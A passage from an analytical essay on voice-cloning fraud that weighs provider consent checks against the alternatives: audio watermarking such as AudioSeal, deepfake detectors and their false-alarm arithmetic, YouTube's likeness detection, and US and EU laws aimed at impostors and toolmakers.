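If providers' clones were much better than those from open models, a blocked user who switched to an open model would be a less convincing impostor, so the checks would do some good even if $s$ were 1.

There is little direct evidence either way. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) write in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that recent open models have brought "state-of-the-art quality to local models", but they make the claim in passing and cite another work for it. Their study catalogues 82 risks of synthetic voices, based on 569 recorded incidents and 1,067 reports from people in the United States, and includes no listening test. The similarity scores for XTTS and its successors don't settle the question either, because they compare open models with one another.

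An impostor needs only a clone that is good enough for the purpose. In a 2025 *Scientific Reports* paper quoted by the Joint Economic Committee, Barrington, Cooper and Farid concluded that people are "poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones", and they expected AI voices to become indistinguishable from real ones soon. If listeners already struggle to tell the difference, a modestly better clone helps a fraudster little.

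In February 2024, Consumer Reports asked its members about calls that mimicked someone they knew. Several of the replies that Brookman included in his testimony support the same conclusion. A man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence was fooled by a caller posing as his nephew, who knew family details and begged him not to tell the nephew's father. A New Yorker went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who said it was a scam.

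Most of the people who saw through such calls relied on something other than the sound of the voice. One woman noticed that the caller said "Gramma", when her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". Another heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing, then checked a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. Nobody analysed the audio, so some of these voices may have belonged to human actors. But if an actor can fool a frightened grandparent, an open model probably can too.

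Rahul Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, said in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace of these scams and "the believability of the voice" had fundamentally changed. His company sells protection against them, but the members' stories support his point about believability.

Quality probably matters more when the audience has time to listen again. A forged recording of a politician has to get past journalists and forensic software, and a film studio will notice a flat delivery that a panicking relative would miss. Quality is a weak reason to expect consent checks to prevent ordinary telephone fraud.

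### What Senator Hassan asked the companies

Providers could supply at least one of the missing numbers. On 16 April 2026 Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and Veed. She asked ElevenLabs whether it makes speakers record in real time or read a unique script, and how it ensures that the audio they submit for verification is authentic. She also asked how many attempts at non-consensual cloning the company has detected, and how many of those it caught before and after the clone was created.

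ElevenLabs blocks the voices of several hundred public figures, which it calls "no-go voices". Hassan asks what percentage of attempts the block stops and how the company keeps banned users from coming back.

Full answers would give a rough value for $b$, but it would probably be too high. Suppose a company catches 80 attempts before a clone exists and 20 afterwards, and never notices another 100. It would calculate from its records that it blocked 80% of attempts, when the true figure is 40%.

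None of the four companies appears to have published the counts. *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* reports that ElevenLabs told Axios it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on celebrities' voices and automated and human review. The other three did not immediately reply. ElevenLabs acknowledges on its website that its safeguards sometimes "fail to catch malicious" users, but doesn't say how often. Hassan told Marketplace in November that the private sector has "a spotty record" on scams. She talked about banks and social media platforms but did not mention voice-cloning companies.

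Her questions don't cover where blocked users go, and no single provider could tell her. A company like Pindrop might be able to, because it can match a clip to the software that made it. It could try this with Speechify, which decided to end unverified cloning through its API on 23 September 2026. If fraudulent clips from Speechify fell after that date and those from other tools rose by the same number, $s$ would be close to 1. A smaller rise would suggest that some people had given up. The comparison would have to separate clips made through the API from those made in Speechify's consumer app.

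## Watermarking, detection and liability for users as alternatives

Provider consent checks cannot stop someone from cloning a voice at home with open-source tools, and any proposed alternative must be tested against the same objection. A watermark might remain in the audio as it is shared, a detector might identify cloned speech when it is received, and a law might punish the impostor regardless of the software used.

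### How AudioSeal marks speech

Researchers at Meta introduced AudioSeal, a watermark for generated speech, in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024). It uses two neural networks that are trained together. The first, the generator, takes in finished speech as a waveform of 16,000 numbers (samples) per second and outputs another, very faint waveform of the same length. If $s$ is the speech and $\delta$ is the watermark, the listener hears $s+\delta$ and should not notice a difference.

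The second network, the detector, scores every sample from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to carry the watermark. To judge a whole clip, the software averages the scores and flags the clip if the average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. The individual scores also show where the watermark starts and stops, so AudioSeal can pick out one generated sentence in an otherwise genuine recording.

The generator can also hide a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 identifiers. A company could assign one to each version of its model. The detector reads the bits and chooses the known identifier that matches the most of them.

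A louder watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear, so the training has to balance two objectives. For detection, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y_t\log D_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-D_t)\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of samples, $D_t$ is the detector's score for sample $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if that sample carries the watermark and 0 if it doesn't. The result is small when the scores are close to 1 on marked samples and close to 0 on all others. During training, the software replaces random stretches of marked speech with the original, with silence or with another recording, so that the detector learns where a watermark ends. It also applies ordinary edits such as compression, so that both networks learn to cope with them.

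For inaudibility, several penalties keep the marked speech close to the original. The new one relies on auditory masking, the ear's failure to notice a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same moment and pitch. The software divides the audio into short windows $w$ and frequency bands $b$ and computes

$$l_b^w = \text{Loudness}(\delta_b^w)-\text{Loudness}(s_b^w)$$

for each. The penalty gives most weight to the places where this difference is largest, which pushes the watermark into parts of the signal where the speech drowns it out.

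In the 2024 tests, AudioSeal's detector separated 10,000 marked clips from 10,000 unmarked ones without error when the clips were unedited. San Roman and colleagues then repeated the test with 14 kinds of edit and reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random marked clip scores higher than a random unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AudioSeal averaged 0.97, compared with 0.84 for WavMark, the best earlier method, but one edit lowered AudioSeal's AUC to 0.61. Listeners rated marked speech at 77 out of 100 and the originals at 80.

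Identifying the source was harder. With 10,000 possible identifiers and the same edits, AudioSeal detected and correctly attributed 56% of clips, and misattributed 12% of those it detected. A provider could use such an identifier to recognise its own model, but accusing one customer among thousands on that evidence alone would be rash.

San Roman and colleagues also found that the watermark is far easier to defeat for people who hold the detector's weights, and advise keeping the weights private. The drawback is that anyone who wants to check a recording then has to go through the watermark's owner.

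### Putting the mark into the model

AudioSeal's generator adds a watermark after the speech model has produced the audio. When both run on a provider's servers, the customer receives only watermarked audio. But someone who runs an open model at home can skip the watermarking step, just as they can delete Hugging Face's consent gate.

*Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by Meta's researchers, takes up this problem by training a model to produce watermarked audio by itself. The researchers used MusicGen, an open music generator. MusicGen learns from compressed codes instead of raw sound, so they first trained a version of AudioSeal whose watermark survives the compression. They then watermarked all 20,000 hours of the training music and trained MusicGen on it from scratch. The model learned the watermark along with the other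 features of the music.

The detector recognised about 99% of the watermarked model's output and wrongly flagged two or three in 10,000 other clips. Listeners rated the watermarked model's music about as highly as music from an unmarked MusicGen. Users can easily replace the decoder that turns a model's codes into sound, but detection accuracy stayed between 95% and 99% when the researchers did so.

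Further training on unmarked music weakened the mark. At a threshold that wrongly flags one clip in 1,000, the detection rate fell from 98% to 77% after the gentlest training and to about 2% after the most aggressive. The most aggressive training also changed the output so much that the researchers thought starting from the marked model might no longer be worthwhile.

This matters for voice cloning because people routinely fine-tune speech models. But they use minutes of speech, whereas the researchers used a new music collection about as large as the original one. The mark might survive ordinary fine-tuning much better than it survived theirs, though a test on music can't confirm this.

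Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) independently reports that even inaudible watermarks in training data can noticeably change a music model's output. *P2Mark* (2025) applies the approach to speech by building the watermark into the model's parameters, and is comparably robust to AudioSeal and WavMark. *DualMark* (2025) adds a second watermark that identifies the training data.

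Training from scratch may also become unnecessary. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* presents a way to teach a generative model to mark its own output, but for images rather than speech.

Built-in watermarks can't mark speech from models that people already have, because developers have to add them before release. An impostor who wants unmarked speech can keep using an existing model such as XTTS. Built-in watermarks could therefore reduce the problem of open models only gradually, as old models fall out of use, and only if every developer of a new model includes them.

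### Robustness in later tests

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of audio watermarks, surveyed 22 of them and tested the nine for which the team could reproduce working code. It applied 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations to both speech and music, and every watermark failed against some of them. It also points out that a company can't repair a watermark in audio it has already released.

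Newer watermarks survive distortion better, but detectors still miss some of them. *SSTMark* (2026) reports an average detection rate under distortion of 90.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 83.4% at a 0.1% rate. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) improves on earlier methods under one family of distortions that substantially degrades many of them, but does slightly worse under some others.

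These tests involved deliberate or severe processing, but an angry former partner who clones a voice on a website may not know that a watermark exists. The friction argument for consent checks also applies to watermarks, because one that experts can defeat may still identify most clips from casual users. Watermarking is much weaker against organised fraudsters, who only have to learn how to avoid a watermark once.

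### What a missing watermark means

A missing watermark is little help in judging whether a recording is AI-made, as Google's SynthID shows. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a user can upload an audio file of less than an hour to the Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. Gemini checks for SynthID but recognises only content from Google's own tools. It can't yet recognise output from other companies that have adopted SynthID.

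Gemini would therefore find no SynthID mark in a clone made with XTTS, just as it would find none in a genuine recording. Google warns users that a file without the mark may come from another company's AI. It also says that such a file did not come from Google's AI. That claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. Gemini also checks Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and editing history, but a home user can produce audio without those too.

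Finding a watermark is much more useful than not finding one. If a provider finds its own mark in a fraudulent call, it knows that one of its customers probably made the audio and can search its records.

### Detecting clones without a watermark

A detector that looks for traces of generation needs no cooperation from whoever made the clone. A bank or telephone company could run one on incoming calls, whether the voice came from ElevenLabs or from an open-source tool on a laptop. In principle, detection therefore avoids the objection to consent checks, but accuracy is a problem.

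In October 2026 the most accurate detectors on a leaderboard run by the company Podonos made three errors in 4,524 clips. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the winning company, report this result in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Half of the clips were real and half came from about 25 speech systems, including ElevenLabs and Chatterbox. The commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 53.7% of the real speech. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%.

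The leaderboard probably overstates how accurate the best detectors are. Its real speech comes from three public collections, which any developer can use to train a detector. Most of the companies ran their detectors themselves and sent in the answers. Under the current rules, companies see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate telephone lines, the condition that matters most for fraud, but has not yet published results for them.

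Detectors have done worse on audio from outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on material that circulated in 2024, and the best commercial detector was right 89% of the time and missed 16% of the fakes. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on social media deepfakes in 14 languages. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real speech, so 50% is no better than guessing.

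Detectors can fail on unfamiliar synthetic speech partly because each speech model leaves its own traces. *TwinShift* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) paired six synthesis systems with separate groups of speakers and found that detectors performed poorly when both the system and the speakers were new. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12,000 clips generated with three recent models and found that detectors that worked on one model could fail on another. The exception was a detector from the researchers' own company, which had near-perfect results on all three. Open models make this problem worse because anyone can alter one and produce speech that is new to every detector.

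Watermarks can interfere with detection. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports that adding a watermark called PerTh to genuine English speech raised a commercial detector's false alarm rate from about 4% to 13%. The detector had apparently been trained on so many watermarked fakes that it learned to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery. The test used only 100 clips per watermark, but the result is a problem for plans to combine watermarking with detection.

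### Why rare clones produce mostly false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 telephone calls contain a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. In general, if $p$ is the share of calls with a clone, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

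$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The first row of the table shows this example. The second gives the detector roughly the error rates of the leaderboard's winner, and the third makes clones a hundred times more common. The clone counts are invented.

| Clones per million calls | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
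| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

If a telephone company cut off every flagged call, most of the callers it cut off would be real grandchildren. It could show a warning instead, but customers who see a hundred false warnings for each true one will learn to ignore them. Detectors are more useful when someone already has reason to be suspicious, as with a leaked recording of a politician, because $p$ is then much higher. The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors, though some have far lower false alarm rates.

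Human listeners raise false alarms too. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that people's accuracy on genuine audio had fallen from 72.7% in a 2021 study to 64.1%, meaning they mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes. Their accuracy on fake audio had barely changed, at about 71%.

### Voice matching on YouTube

A platform can narrow its search to particular people. Participants in YouTube's likeness detection, which began with faces, submit a government identity document and a video of themselves. According to YouTube, software then scans each new upload once for their faces, and they can request the removal of AI-generated videos. Some matches are real footage, and YouTube may reject a request if the video is parody or satire.

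YouTube began extending its likeness detection to voices in 2026. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an additional layer meant to make existing matches more accurate. On 4 December, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced a separate tool that searches YouTube for AI-generated imitations of participating artists' singing voices. When it finds one, the artist decides whether to ask for its removal.

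YouTube's software works regardless of which tool produced the clone, so it answers the open-model objection for public videos by or about people who have enrolled. It does not cover telephone calls. Demand for removal has also been modest. YouTube told Axios in March 2026 that creators using the face tool had flagged relatively few videos.

Software that matches cloned voices to real people can make many errors. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) compared clones with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, using speaker embeddings and a fixed similarity threshold. With a general-purpose English network, about half the clones of people outside the group matched some actor in it. At the same threshold, the software missed 32% of one system's clones of the actors themselves. A network trained on Japanese voice actors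 reduced the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Kato concludes that such matching can help people find clones but should not trigger penalties automatically. He knows of no platform that uses this exact procedure, and trained actors are an especially hard case because their voices resemble one another and each of them performs in many styles. Given these error rates, YouTube's choice to leave the decision to the artist seems sensible.

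### Laws against users

The law can punish an impostor whether he used a provider or an open model. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent before using them in robocalls. Providers instead check for consent from the person whose voice is cloned. A politician can agree to have his own voice cloned and still break the rule by using it in robocalls to people who never agreed to receive them.

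A bill before the US Senate, the AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026, would make it a crime to use a "digital impersonation" to defraud someone, punishable by up to three years in prison. Biometric Update reports that it would cover convincing imitations of imaginary people as well as real ones. It would therefore apply to romance scammers who use ready-made voices, whom consent checks don't catch. It would also apply to offenders abroad, though American police would still need to get them into custody.

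### Laws that reach the toolmaker

Kato describes Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 as extending the state's right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, to voices and to tools whose primary purpose is voice cloning. People are liable for unauthorised use and distribution, so making a clone is not in itself an offence. It is debatable whether a general speech model like XTTS has cloning people without permission as its primary purpose. Even a clear win in court would not delete the copies of XTTS that people already have.

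The NO FAKES Act of 2026, introduced in Congress as S. 4591 and H.R. 8915, would give people a national right to control AI replicas of their voice and likeness. According to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the NO FAKES Act*, people could demand the prompt removal of unauthorised replicas without going to court. Platforms and services that knowingly help distribute such replicas would be liable, with exceptions for news reporting, parody and criticism. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

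The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed the 2025 version of the bill. It argued that the bill would push platforms to filter lawful speech, discourage legitimate software by imposing liability for tools, and let rights holders unmask anonymous users with a subpoena no judge had reviewed. Developers of open models have particular reason to worry about liability for tools, because they can't see how people use a downloaded model or take it back.

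Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio to mark that audio in a form that software can read. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover this duty. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duty from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since negotiated extra time for systems already on the market. The rule could make built-in watermarks more common in new open models, but if a developer complies by adding a separate watermarking step, home users can still skip that step.

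### Finding the user

A law against impostors is useful only if someone can identify them. A provider's records can help, as they did in the Biden robocall case. When Senator Hassan wrote to four companies, she also asked whether they keep information about where audio came from and whether they report offenders to the police.

Running XTTS on a laptop creates no such record outside the laptop. Investigators may still find the user through the phone number, the bank account that received the money or the profile that posted the clip. A careless former partner will often leave one of these traces, but a scam centre that routes its calls and payments through other people's accounts may leave nothing that identifies its members.
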